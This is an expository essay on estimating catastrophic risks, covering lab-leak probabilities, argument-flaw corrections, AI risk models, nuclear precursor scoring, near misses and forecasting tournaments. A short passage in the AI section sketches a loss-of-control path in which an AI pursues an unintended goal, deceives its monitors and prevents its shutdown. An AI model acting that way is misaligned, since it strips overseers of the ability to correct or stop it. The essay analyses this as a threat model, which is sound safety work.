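Together these divide the risk by about 39 million. Three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, contribute a factor of 100,000, while the accident data that both sides shared contribute a factor of only 14.

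Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. With no infections observed, the rule of three gives an upper limit three times as high as his. The reports also mix laboratories with different safety levels and don't say how many years belong to each, so the total number of years is too large to give an upper limit. They called the factor of 10 arbitrary. Many workers in the accident data were already vaccinated or treated promptly, so dividing by 2.9 and 5 counts some of that protection twice. They estimated from clinical studies that vaccination and drugs together make an infected person five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

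Their most important objection is that the safeguards are not independent. Drugs and quarantine help only if someone notices the exposure. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was harmless. Sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff at the sending laboratory do not protect the people who open the package at the receiving one.

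Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a model of laboratory escapes in which an infection went undetected about 5% to 15% of the time. We can use the lower figure to see what this does to Fouchier's two factors of 100. If they apply in full to 95% of infections and not at all to the other 5%, the remaining risk is

$$0.95 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.05$$

Together the two factors then divide the risk by 20 instead of 10,000. An unnoticed infection is a common cause, because it defeats several protections at once. (Vaccination would still help somewhat, so 20 is a little too low.)

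Fouchier reasonably argues that a specialised laboratory should be safer than the average one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that risk assessors should take the extra precautions into account. He also noted that a decade of such transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of 5% to 60% has a weakness too, because it assumes the virus can spread among people, which no one can ethically test. But Fouchier can't easily use this doubt to defend the research, because if adaptation to ferrets reveals little about spread among people, the experiments are also less useful for predicting pandemics.

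Lipsitch and Inglesby make a better case than Fouchier for how to structure the calculation. Multiplying many safety factors together gives a believable probability only if the safeguards fail independently, and several of Fouchier's depend on the same person noticing the same accident.

The estimated benefit of stopping the research depends on whose figures are used. The ethics paper *Gain-of-Function Research* relays a calculation, based on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, of up to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier's probability would imply about 0.04 expected deaths per laboratory-year, even if a pandemic killed 1.4 billion people. Closing one laboratory for a year would avert the expected deaths for that year, whichever estimate is right.

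Later estimates were far closer to the higher figure. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Even the low end of that range is over 600,000 times Fouchier's figure for his own laboratory. Gryphon's range covers the whole country, but that explains little of the gap because few laboratories do such work. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 worldwide in 2017 that were working on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals.

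### The chance that the argument is wrong

A figure like once in 33 billion years is also suspicious for a more general reason: people make mistakes far more often than that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its argument is sound. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the argument being sound. The probability we want is

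$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so we give it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, we think a catastrophe unlikely, and give that 1 in 1,000 too:

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same formula applies to the flu dispute. Someone who is 99% sure of Fouchier's estimate, and would otherwise accept the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's, should put the risk at about one in a million per laboratory-year, more than 30,000 times Fouchier's figure.

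A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is a low estimate for scientific work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying mistakes.

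They divide the possible flaws into three kinds, and each has caused a well-known failure. The calculation can be wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. The model can leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test ignored reactions in one form of lithium, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The underlying theory can also be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats its interior.

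One objection is that a flaw in an estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for most estimates. If a report puts a risk at 10%, allowing for mistakes could move the estimate up or down, usually not far. But an estimate of one in a billion can hardly go lower, and almost any alternative would be higher. By the same reasoning, allowing for mistakes should lower an estimate that is extremely close to certainty.

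Another objection is that the argument would apply even to dropping a pencil, since nobody can show with certainty that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and we should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk still rises to about one in ten million.

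The main example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that critics feared might create a black hole able to swallow the Earth. The discussion begins with an earlier accelerator in the United States. A safety analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put that accelerator's risk of producing a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is over a million times the risk it was meant to establish.

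Ord and colleagues say the analysis was flawed because it relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies without allowing for the anthropic shadow. The accelerator had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this. If Thomas's reply to the shadow argument is right, the original argument needed less correction than they thought, but such arguments would look no more reliable, because the correction would then be mistaken.

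Ord and colleagues asked how small the risk from the Large Hadron Collider would have to be to count as acceptable. They counted the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths and, for illustration, set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. The chance that the safety argument is flawed and disaster follows must then be below 1.5 in ten million. If the safety report had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without a separate argument, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the report.

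The weak point is $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$. A mistake in a safety argument does not make the disaster likely. Most machines would not destroy the Earth even if nobody had written a safety report about them, and a physicist could reasonably put the figure for a collider far below 0.15%. The reply about the pencil depends on a judgement of the same kind. The final answer depends mostly on $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, but the formula doesn't give its value. The collider's years of operation without a disaster don't help much either, since we would expect the same record whether the yearly risk was one in a billion or one in a million.

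Further independent arguments can reduce the doubt. A 2008 analysis of the black hole question gave three. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and then the ones that cosmic rays produce would already have done visible damage. If they were stable and neutral, they would either need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a 1-in-100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But arguments that rest on the same physics can fail together, for the same reason that safeguards can.

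An error in the argument also changes how much a safeguard matters. Suppose a safeguard halves the one-in-a-billion risk in the report but does nothing about dangers the report missed. The true total is about one in a million, so the safeguard removes 0.05% of it, not half. Like the common cause in the earlier example, the unknown flaw makes the total risk higher and the known safeguard less important.

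### Risk models for AI

Researchers have recently applied the same methods to artificial intelligence. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure developed at the research organisation SaferAI. They pick a scenario, such as criminals extorting a small company with ransomware, and divide it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps an attempt must get through and the damage if it succeeds. They first estimate these without AI, mainly from past incidents, which gives the baseline risk. Experts then judge how each number would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve test problems of a given difficulty. The increase over the baseline is the marginal risk:

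$$\Delta = N_1 P_1 h_1 - N_0 P_0 h_0$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $P$ is the chance that one succeeds, and $h$ is the harm if it does. The subscript 1 means attacks with AI, and 0 means attacks without it. This is the averted-burden calculation in reverse, because it measures added harm instead of prevented harm.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts figures into this equation for cyberattacks. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and calculates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add about $68 billion. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, access restrictions would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure. This result is useful for judging prevention because it gives a safeguard a target that auditors could test.

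The $68 billion is a rough illustration. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves and assumed that AI does not help defenders. The 90% confidence interval for the $500 billion runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the result scales with it, from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Replacing the $500 billion with the $16.6 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2024 would lower the result to about $2 billion.

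Cyber models have the advantage that analysts can find out when the models are wrong. If a model predicts ten times more damage and yearly damage stays flat, Murray and colleagues count that as significant evidence against the model. Better defences could also explain the flat figures, as in the ransomware case, but analysts would at least have a discrepancy to investigate. They can also check individual steps using security firms' breach reports and AI systems' results in simulated attacks. In one 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed every step in 6 of 10 attempts, which no model released before April 2026 had done even once.

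Murray and colleagues also tested their expert review by giving a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified. The specialist objected to all three. This suggests that experts in a field with plenty of data can recognise a bad number, though the test involved only one specialist and three false numbers.

Deliberate biological attacks offer few such checks. Anterola and colleagues say that there have been effectively no sophisticated attempts in modern times, that nobody has observed the full chain succeed and that the death toll is hypothetical. They write that the model "cannot be back-tested against outcomes that do not exist". Laboratory accidents, however, are on record. *Modeling the effects of routine screening* refers to more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. Lipsitch and Inglesby could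 therefore start from data, while someone modelling a terrorist attack has to start from judgement.

Researchers can still test parts of a biological attack, but mostly the parts that depend on information, which limits what they can infer about the whole attack. If people without AI already had an 80% chance of completing a planning step, perfect assistance with that step would multiply the probability of a complete attack by at most 1.25. The physical steps probably matter more, and there are fewer tests of them. Anterola and colleagues conclude that for biological attacks they can specify what researchers need to measure but not a usable threshold.

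Attackers also choose their route, which affects how much a safeguard helps. Suppose there are two ways into a system and each works 30% of the time. An attacker who can try both independently succeeds 51% of the time, so blocking one lowers the risk to 30%, a cut of about two-fifths. If the attacker can try only one, they will switch to the open route, so blocking the other doesn't lower the risk. Murray and colleagues distinguish these cases in their model, and an evaluator who doesn't could give full credit to a safeguard that only redirects attackers.

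Dependence is a problem here as well. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook it. Murray and colleagues explain how to represent a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, that makes every step of an attack easier. But for simplicity they left some links out of their cyber models, including the link that more people may attempt an attack when it is more likely to succeed. Suppose we think it equally likely that there will be 10 attempts with a 1% chance of success each or 100 attempts with a 10% chance each. The expected number of successes is 5.05. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success gives 55 × 5.5%, or 3.03, which is 40% too low.

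A tree also omits any path that nobody thought of. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but Jackson and colleagues doubt that this is possible for AI systems that perform many kinds of task in open-ended settings. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this inability to list the possible catastrophes as the central limitation of current AI risk analysis. They propose that one group keep inventing detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. This would reduce the number of unimagined disasters, but nobody could say by how much. Some risk models include a "leak" term, an allowance for paths missing from the diagram. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the term's importance but set it to zero for simplicity. Ord and colleagues' formula suggests that for a very small risk, this term could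 make up most of the total probability.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is even harder to model. Murray and colleagues note that it has no baseline in the usual sense. For criminal attacks on companies, the baseline is the rate of attacks before criminals had AI. Losing control of an advanced AI system was impossible before such systems existed, so the risk without AI is zero and the marginal risk from AI is the whole risk.

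That zero doesn't help anyone judge a safeguard, which requires comparing the same AI system with and without it. Anterola and colleagues faced a related difficulty with AI that automates AI research. They expect it to raise the risk of losing control, but judged that they could not model the paths to harm because the development is unprecedented. Instead they proposed a warning threshold based on speed. An AI system would cross it by making AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

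An analyst could still draw a tree for loss of control. A system would have to pursue a goal its developers did not intend, get past their tests and monitoring, and then keep people from shutting it down. Researchers can study the early steps in existing systems, but they have no record of the last one. The steps are also unlikely to be independent. A system capable enough to deceive one monitor may well be able to deceive the others, so greater capability could be a common cause that defeats every safeguard in the tree.

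## Learning from near misses

The later steps of an accident tree are easier to judge when real events have already completed the earlier ones. A near miss, or precursor, is an event that completes some of the steps to a disaster and then stops. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, so the supersonic airliner looked like the safest plane in the world. Then debris on a runway burst a tyre, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman points out that Concorde tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and that more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank, so the first two of the four steps were on record years before the crash.

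The connection is easier to see afterwards, though. Concordes had also lost pieces of their rudders in flight, and a 1998 review of their engines classed 55 problems as significant risks. An analyst at the time would have had many warnings and no obvious way to rank them. To estimate the probability of a disaster from near misses, we need to know how far each one went toward disaster and how likely it was to go further.

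### Scoring an incident at a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been estimating this for reactors since soon after the Three Mile Island accident. In 1978, before the accident, a committee reviewing the 1975 reactor study WASH-1400 had urged the NRC to analyse dangerous sequences of events as they appeared in real plants. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure.

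Federal rules require nuclear plants to report certain incidents. A contractor, the Idaho National Laboratory, checks the 100 to 200 reports that arrive each year against a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power, and drops about 85% of the reports. NRC analysts study the rest. When a simple check isn't enough, they enter the incident into a computer model of that plant, built from event trees and fault trees, and calculate the chance that it would have damaged the reactor core.

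The invented reactor from the previous section shows the arithmetic. It has two backup generators that each fail 1 time in 50, and attempts to restore power in time fail 1 time in 10. Suppose the grid loses power, both generators start and nothing else happens. Because the power cut has occurred, its own probability drops out, and the chance of a meltdown given the power cut is

$$0.02 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 4 \times 10^{-5}$$

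If one generator had been out for maintenance that day, the chance would have been 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 500. Plant workers might not have noticed any difference, but the danger would have been 50 times as high.

A fault can receive a score even if it has no consequences. Suppose inspectors discover that one generator has been broken for three months, but the grid never failed during that time. The chance of a meltdown by this path over those months was about 50 in a million instead of the usual 1 in a million, so the fault's score is the difference, 49 in a million.

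The NRC counts an incident as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. For reactor shutdowns, the threshold is higher at some plants. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in 2024 scored 6 in a million and did not count as a precursor because the threshold there was 18 in a million. Scores above 1 in 1,000 are rare, but the Davis-Besse plant has had more than one. In 1985 it lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, and an operator's mistake then cut off the emergency supply. That incident scored about 1 in 100. In 2002 damage to the lid of its reactor vessel, together with other faults, scored 6 in 1,000.

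### Ten years of precursors

Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Screening removed 141 of them, and the other 24 yielded nine precursors. Inspectors identified a tenth, a generator failure at Waterford that had no report. There were 74 precursors in 2015–2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began.

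Two of the 74 events, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each carried as much risk as 67 of the others. If the industry had prevented half of the other 72, the number of events would have fallen by nearly half, but the total risk by less than a fifth.

Adding up the scores gives the number of meltdowns we would expect if the same incidents happened again with different luck. The two highest scores were each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. If they make up 65% of the total, all 74 incidents add up to between 0.0003 and 0.003 expected meltdowns. Over roughly 950 reactor-years, that is between 1 in 3 million and 1 in 300,000 per reactor per year, at least 15 times lower than the 1 in 20,000 in WASH-1400.

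Some of that improvement is probably real. But the sum leaves out incidents below the threshold, and it can't include dangers missing from the plant models. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its models only in December 2017 and high winds in 2020, and most still lack fires or floods that start inside the plant. Analysts try to allow for these separately, with rougher methods.

Hunter finds no significant trend over the decade in either the number of precursors or their total risk. The report concludes from the absence of a rising trend that "current agency oversight programs and licensing activities remain effective", which is more than the data can support.

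One reason is that 74 events are too few to reveal a moderate change. If the true rate had risen by 30% between the first five years and the last five, a simple comparison of the two halves would have missed the rise about four times in five. Changes are much harder to detect in the dangerous incidents that make up most of the risk. Two in a decade is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from one every 40 years to seven every ten years. There were 16 precursors involving failed diesel generators in the last three years, equalling the highest three-year total in the programme's history, and even that isn't a significant trend.

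The other problem would remain even with perfect data. A flat precursor rate doesn't show that oversight works unless the rate would have risen without it. If ageing equipment was pushing the rate up, holding it level was an achievement, but if better equipment was pushing it down, something else went wrong to keep it level. To tell which happened, the NRC would need to know how many precursors similar plants have with less oversight. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts 95 reactors in the same oversight process, with 90 in the top performance category and five with problems to resolve. We can't use those five as a comparison group, because they were singled out for their problems.

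The agency could get a better comparison by introducing a new inspection rule first at a randomly chosen half of the plants. But the whole fleet produces only about seven precursors a year, so even if the rule halved the rate, the agency would need about 12 years of data to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

Equipment is easier to evaluate than oversight because analysts can rescore old incidents with a safeguard added or removed. In the invented reactor, a third generator lowers the score of a power cut from 40 in a million to 0.8 in a million. Rescoring every power cut on record this way would give a decent estimate of what the generator averts, without waiting for a meltdown. This method doesn't work for inspectors because no plant model includes a term for them.

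### Why counting near misses is not enough

The NRC's method depends on knowing the failure rate of the safeguards that held. Without that knowledge, near misses tell us surprisingly little about the chance of disaster. Suppose there have been $k$ near misses in $n$ years and the last safeguard held every time. Near misses occur at a rate of about $k/n$ a year. By the rule of three, the chance that the last safeguard fails could be as high as $3/k$. The ceiling on the yearly rate of disasters is therefore

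$$\frac{k}{n} \times \frac{3}{k} = \frac{3}{n}$$

The number of near misses does not change the upper limit we can put on the risk of nuclear war. Each near miss shows that the danger arises more often, but it is also another test that the last safeguard passed, and these two effects cancel out. The limit is about 3.9% a year whether the 77 years with two or more nuclear powers contained 20 near misses, 200, or none that we know of.

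Reactor analysts avoid this problem because they learn from routine tests how often generators fail, and can pool results from dozens of plants. Because reporting is compulsory, they see most serious incidents, including embarrassing ones. They also have a list of the ways a meltdown could happen that regulators and operators both accept, although it has had gaps, such as earthquakes, which were added late. Analysts of nuclear deterrence have none of these advantages, since they have only one world to observe and governments keep their worst moments secret for decades. Hellman notes that a cooling pump has usually either worked or failed, whereas crises vary by degree and experts can't easily say which of two was more dangerous.

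### From a crisis over Cuba to nuclear war

Hellman has nevertheless tried to estimate the risk of nuclear war from near misses. His *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) explains a calculation first published in 2008. The calculation covers only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba.

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a Cuban crisis | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years |
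| A major crisis follows | 1 in 3 | One of the three |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Judgement, from participants' recollections |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Judgement |

The product is 0.02% to 0.5% a year. The three events were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the first led to a crisis.

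The first two steps are less solid than they look. Splitting the crisis rate into two steps adds no information, because three events in 50 years, times one crisis in three events, is just one crisis in 50 years. If Hellman had found ten potential triggers instead of three, the estimated rate would still be 2% a year. One crisis in 50 years is also thin evidence, compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 11% a year.

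The last two steps have no agreed value. President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put them at about 1 in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, said they hadn't thought there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounts Bundy's and Dillon's views because the two men did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion.

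This is a good reason to distrust Bundy's figure, but Kennedy and his advisers were also unaware of some reassuring facts, so their estimates could have been too high or too low. By Hellman's own account, Soviet leaders drafted an order that would have let their commander in Cuba use the battlefield weapons, but on the defence minister's advice they sent one that forbade it.

It is also unclear whether Kennedy meant any use of nuclear weapons or a full-scale war. If he meant a full-scale war, his odds cover the last two steps together and the yearly risk is 0.7% to 1%. Using Bundy's figure for the third step and Hellman's lowest for the fourth instead gives a yearly risk of 0.002%, up to 500 times smaller. Hellman kept the fourth step as a separate factor to avoid seeming alarmist. Beard and colleagues call this cherry-picking, and they are right that we shouldn't change an estimate because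 of how it will sound.

Studying one incident closely doesn't settle how likely it was to end in catastrophe either. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By one crew member's account, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to arm the nuclear torpedo, until others talked him out of it. Hellman suggests a probability of around 25% that the submarine would have fired, since one of the two officers involved wanted to. At Pristina airport in 1999, a British general refused an American superior's order that might have led to fighting with Russian troops. Hellman's starting estimate of the chance that he would have agreed to it is 50%, again because one of the two officers was in favour. These are reasonable guesses, but they aren't calculated from many observed cases, as a generator's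 failure rate can be.

Hellman later stopped using the chain to get a first estimate. *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, which he wrote in 2020 for a National Research Council study (a different NRC), argues by elimination. A risk of 10% a year is too high, because we would have had less than a 1-in-500 chance of getting through 60 years. A risk of 0.1% a year seems too low to anyone who has studied the close calls. That leaves about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three.

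The upper limit follows from the record of sixty years without nuclear war, but the lower limit doesn't. That record is 1.7 times as probable at an annual risk of 0.1% as at 1%, so the argument against 0.1% depends entirely on how dangerous the close calls were, which is also what Kennedy and Bundy disagreed about.

The estimates also change sharply with current events. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), Hellman compared the risk before the invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk since then to playing once a year. With a six-shot revolver, that is a rise from about 1% a year to 17%. Even at the higher rate, there would be a 58% chance of three years without nuclear war, so if the estimate were wrong, it could take years to find out.

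Near misses are more useful for finding things to fix. Hellman reports that Washington didn't tell Moscow about its procedure for signalling to submarines until after the crisis had begun, and suspects that the details never reached the crews. Agreeing on signals in peacetime would make one known path to war less likely, at almost no cost. We can be fairly confident that such a measure averts some harm, even though estimates of how much could differ by a factor of hundreds.

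### Imagining how it could have gone worse

Insurers have a similar problem with storms and earthquakes, because their records leave out losses that nearly occurred. Woo (2018), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, proposes going back through past events and asking what change could have turned each one into a disaster, and how likely that change was.

The volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat shows what this can add. Before 1995 the standard catalogue listed a single eruption, in 1630, which suggests a rate of about 0.3% a year. The catalogue left out three periods of earthquakes and other unrest in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s, which Woo treats as possible failed eruptions. The formula is

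$$P(\text{eruption}) = \text{rate of unrest} \times P(\text{eruption} \mid \text{unrest})$$

Woo puts the result at about 1% a year. With three periods of unrest in a century, this means roughly one in three would have led to an eruption. The volcano erupted in 1995, and the eruption destroyed the island's capital in 1997.

The quality of a near-miss analysis depends on how well the chance of the worse outcome can be estimated. When Hurricane Ivan was moving towards New Orleans in 2004, forecasters at one stage gave a 25% chance that it would stay on course and hit the city as an extreme storm. That figure came from meteorology, and it was a fair warning a year before Hurricane Katrina. Woo also considers the hijackers who planned to destroy the Eiffel Tower with a passenger jet in 1994. French commandos stormed the plane after an informant revealed the plan. Woo puts the chance that the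 informant would have failed at 10% or more, but no body of data supports that estimate.

Someone with enough imagination can think of a way any event could have become a catastrophe, so Lin, Jenkins and colleagues set rules in *Modeling Downward Counterfactual Events*. Analysts decide in advance which changes they will allow and when they will stop making them. The strictest version forbids any change that makes the event less probable than what happened, while a looser one lets the probability fall, but no lower than a set fraction of the original.

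The 1971 San Fernando earthquake in California killed 64 people and damaged the top of the Van Norman dam. The reservoir was about half full. A year earlier it had been nearly full, and a study estimated that if the dam had failed then, between 71,600 and 123,400 people could have died. Even a 1% chance of the earthquake coming when the reservoir was that full and breaking the dam would add over 700 expected deaths to the 64 recorded.

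Users of both methods need to correct for a bias. Suppose four storms each have a 25% chance of hitting a city, and one does. The expected number of hits is one, but an analyst who counts the storm that hit as a full disaster and the other three as a quarter each gets 1.75. The storm that hit should also count as a quarter, because it could have missed. Woo's best examples may also make the method look better than it is, since we remember Ivan and the unrest on Montserrat partly because of what came next. A fairer test would take every storm that once had a 25% chance of hitting a city and count how many did.

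Analysts of an unprecedented catastrophe have no actual disasters to overcount, but they also have none to check their probabilities against. An analyst who is too pessimistic about every near miss would therefore never find out.

### Reading the same escape in two ways

People can take a near miss as a sign that disaster was close or as a sign that the safeguards work. The Cuban missile crisis supports both views. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* describes many moments when the crisis could have escalated, some caused by missing information and others by subordinates acting improperly. On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without the permission that its orders required. That safeguard failed, but another worked within hours when Kennedy held back from retaliating, even though he and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack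 any missile site that shot down an American spy plane.

The peaceful ending slightly favours Bundy's estimate of the chance of war, 1%, over Kennedy's, 50%. Peace had a 99% chance on Bundy's figure and a 50% chance on Kennedy's, so the evidence is about 2 to 1. The details of the crisis could easily outweigh this. The most important one is whether the thing that stopped the disaster would be there next time. A power plant deserves credit for a second generator that starts when the first fails, because that is part of its design, but not for a reservoir that happens to be half full, which is luck.

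Experiments suggest that people also tend to give credit for luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that managers learn little from near misses because they judge these events as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one of their experiments, all participants saw the same failure data, but only some read an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. This isolates the effect of the near miss because nobody had to guess the underlying odds. If failure data come from 100 attempts, one more attempt without a failure should lower the estimated rate by only about 1%.

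*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later work, co-authored by Matthew Cronin, which found that people who see near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and make riskier choices.

How a near miss is described can reverse its effect. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, where people notice that they escaped, from "vulnerable" ones, where they notice how nearly they were harmed. People who see a past storm as a vulnerable near miss are more likely to prepare for the next one. Dillon believes that the near miss changes how dangerous the hazard feels to people, but not how probable they think it is. If so, better statistics may not be enough to correct the mistake.

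The effect may also be weaker outside the laboratory. Dillon describes a study of South Carolina residents who evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the wasted evacuation had only a minor influence on whether they decided to leave again.

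## Expert forecasts that cannot be scored

Kennedy and Bundy both lived through the Cuban missile crisis, but their estimates of the probability of nuclear war differed by a factor of at least 33. Many estimates of catastrophic risk rest on judgements like theirs. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that put a probability on an existential hazard and found that 45%, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument.

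Opinion can be a good basis for a probability. Weather forecasters and doctors use their judgement daily, and we trust it partly because we can keep checking it against what happens.

### Testing judgement against events

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Beard and colleagues report that most people can learn to state their uncertainty reliably after a few hours of basic training.

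Roger Cooke's method uses calibration to decide how much weight each expert's opinion gets. The experts first answer questions whose answers the organisers know or soon will, giving for each a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Someone whose ranges contain it nine times in ten, and are narrow enough to be useful, gets more weight than someone whose ranges contain it five times in ten. If the first expert gets three times the weight of the second, and they put the chance of a volcanic eruption at 1% and 5%, the combined estimate is 2%, instead of the simple average of 3%. In several studies, weighted estimates have been more accurate than simple averages.

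Forecasting tournaments use scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast $p$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who privately believes the probability is $q$ expects a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

The slope of this expression is $2(p-q)$, so the expected score is lowest when $p = q$, and the forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It also rewards honesty but punishes confident mistakes more, and a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity.

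The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues used Brier scores to identify "superforecasters", people who consistently predicted world events well and outperformed professional intelligence analysts. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to tell superforecasters from lucky guessers. Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters were significantly less successful at predicting events more than 12 months away.

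Calibration questions, Cooke's weights and scoring rules all depend on questions whose answers become known. Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 could not be scored if extinction happened, because nobody would be left to score them. If humanity survives, the scores will come too late and will hardly separate the forecasters. Survival would favour a forecast of 0.38% over one of 3% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

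### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 3% and 0.38% figures are median estimates of AI extinction risk by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest attempt so far to forecast existential risks. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works with the economist Ezra Karger, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, of whom 80 were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants forecast alone, then joined teams, exchanged arguments and revised their numbers. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for accurately predicting what other participants would say.

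In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this the best-run exercise of its kind and use its results to argue that such numbers are guesses. The table gives the spread of estimates for the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

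A quarter of the AI experts gave probabilities of 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave probabilities close to zero. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, those two quartiles differ by a factor of at least 100.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary, reports that the median estimated probability of extinction from any cause was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

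Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because no result would soon embarrass them. Consistent with this, those most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried the others were. But an unbiased forecaster who expects danger only from much more capable systems would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years.

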